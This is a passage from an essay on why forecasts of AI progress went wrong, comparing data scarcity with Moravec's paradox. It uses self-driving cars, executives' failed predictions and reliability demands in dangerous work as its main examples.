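Scarce data would produce much the same pattern as Moravec's paradox. People have written down vast amounts of text, code and mathematics, while recordings of hands folding shirts are rare. We can't use the forecasts to separate the two explanations, because the tasks that evolution prepared us for are mostly the ones that nobody needed to write down. Driving is a partial exception, since it depends on perception but carmakers have recorded billions of miles of it. Self-driving cars reached the public before laundry-folding robots did, even though driving is far more dangerous. This suggests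 that data matters, but driving has also attracted far more money and is mechanically simple. Brooks points out that a car has three main controls, while a humanoid robot has around 80 joints.

Cars also have to run smaller models than office AI can, for reasons unrelated to the stakes. They have to react quickly, and a more powerful chip uses more of the battery. One commenter on Christiano's post estimated that Tesla's driving chip used less than 1% of the battery's energy. A chip ten times as powerful would cut the car's range by about 6%, and another tenfold increase would reduce it drastically.

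Company incentives explain the public promises about driving better than they explain the delay. Brooks has tracked 20 predictions that executives made in or before 2017, and by his strict count, all 18 that were due by the end of 2025 failed. In 2019, Elon Musk said that within a year Tesla would have a million cars on the road that needed no attention from their drivers. Yet most people Christiano asked privately in 2016 thought that even a 50% chance of self-driving cars in ten cities by 2023 was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. Three people are a tiny sample, but their answers suggest that some insiders had more accurate expectations than those in the headlines. Incentives also can't explain Christiano's own error, since he was not selling cars, or why academics were so pessimistic about mathematics.

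Low error tolerance probably explains part of the delay in driving. In 2019, Brooks blamed the delay on edge cases, and Christiano concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than it looks from outside. Christiano expected this gap throughout machine learning, but he thought it was a mistake to infer from driving alone that reliability would hold back AI in general, because most jobs require far less vigilance.

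The forecasts can't show how large this effect is, because both of the survey's dangerous jobs, truck driving and surgery, are also physical. To separate the effect of danger from that of physical work, we would need old forecasts for dangerous work done entirely on a screen, such as air traffic control. Radiology comes closest, but for most scans there is time for a second reader to check the result.
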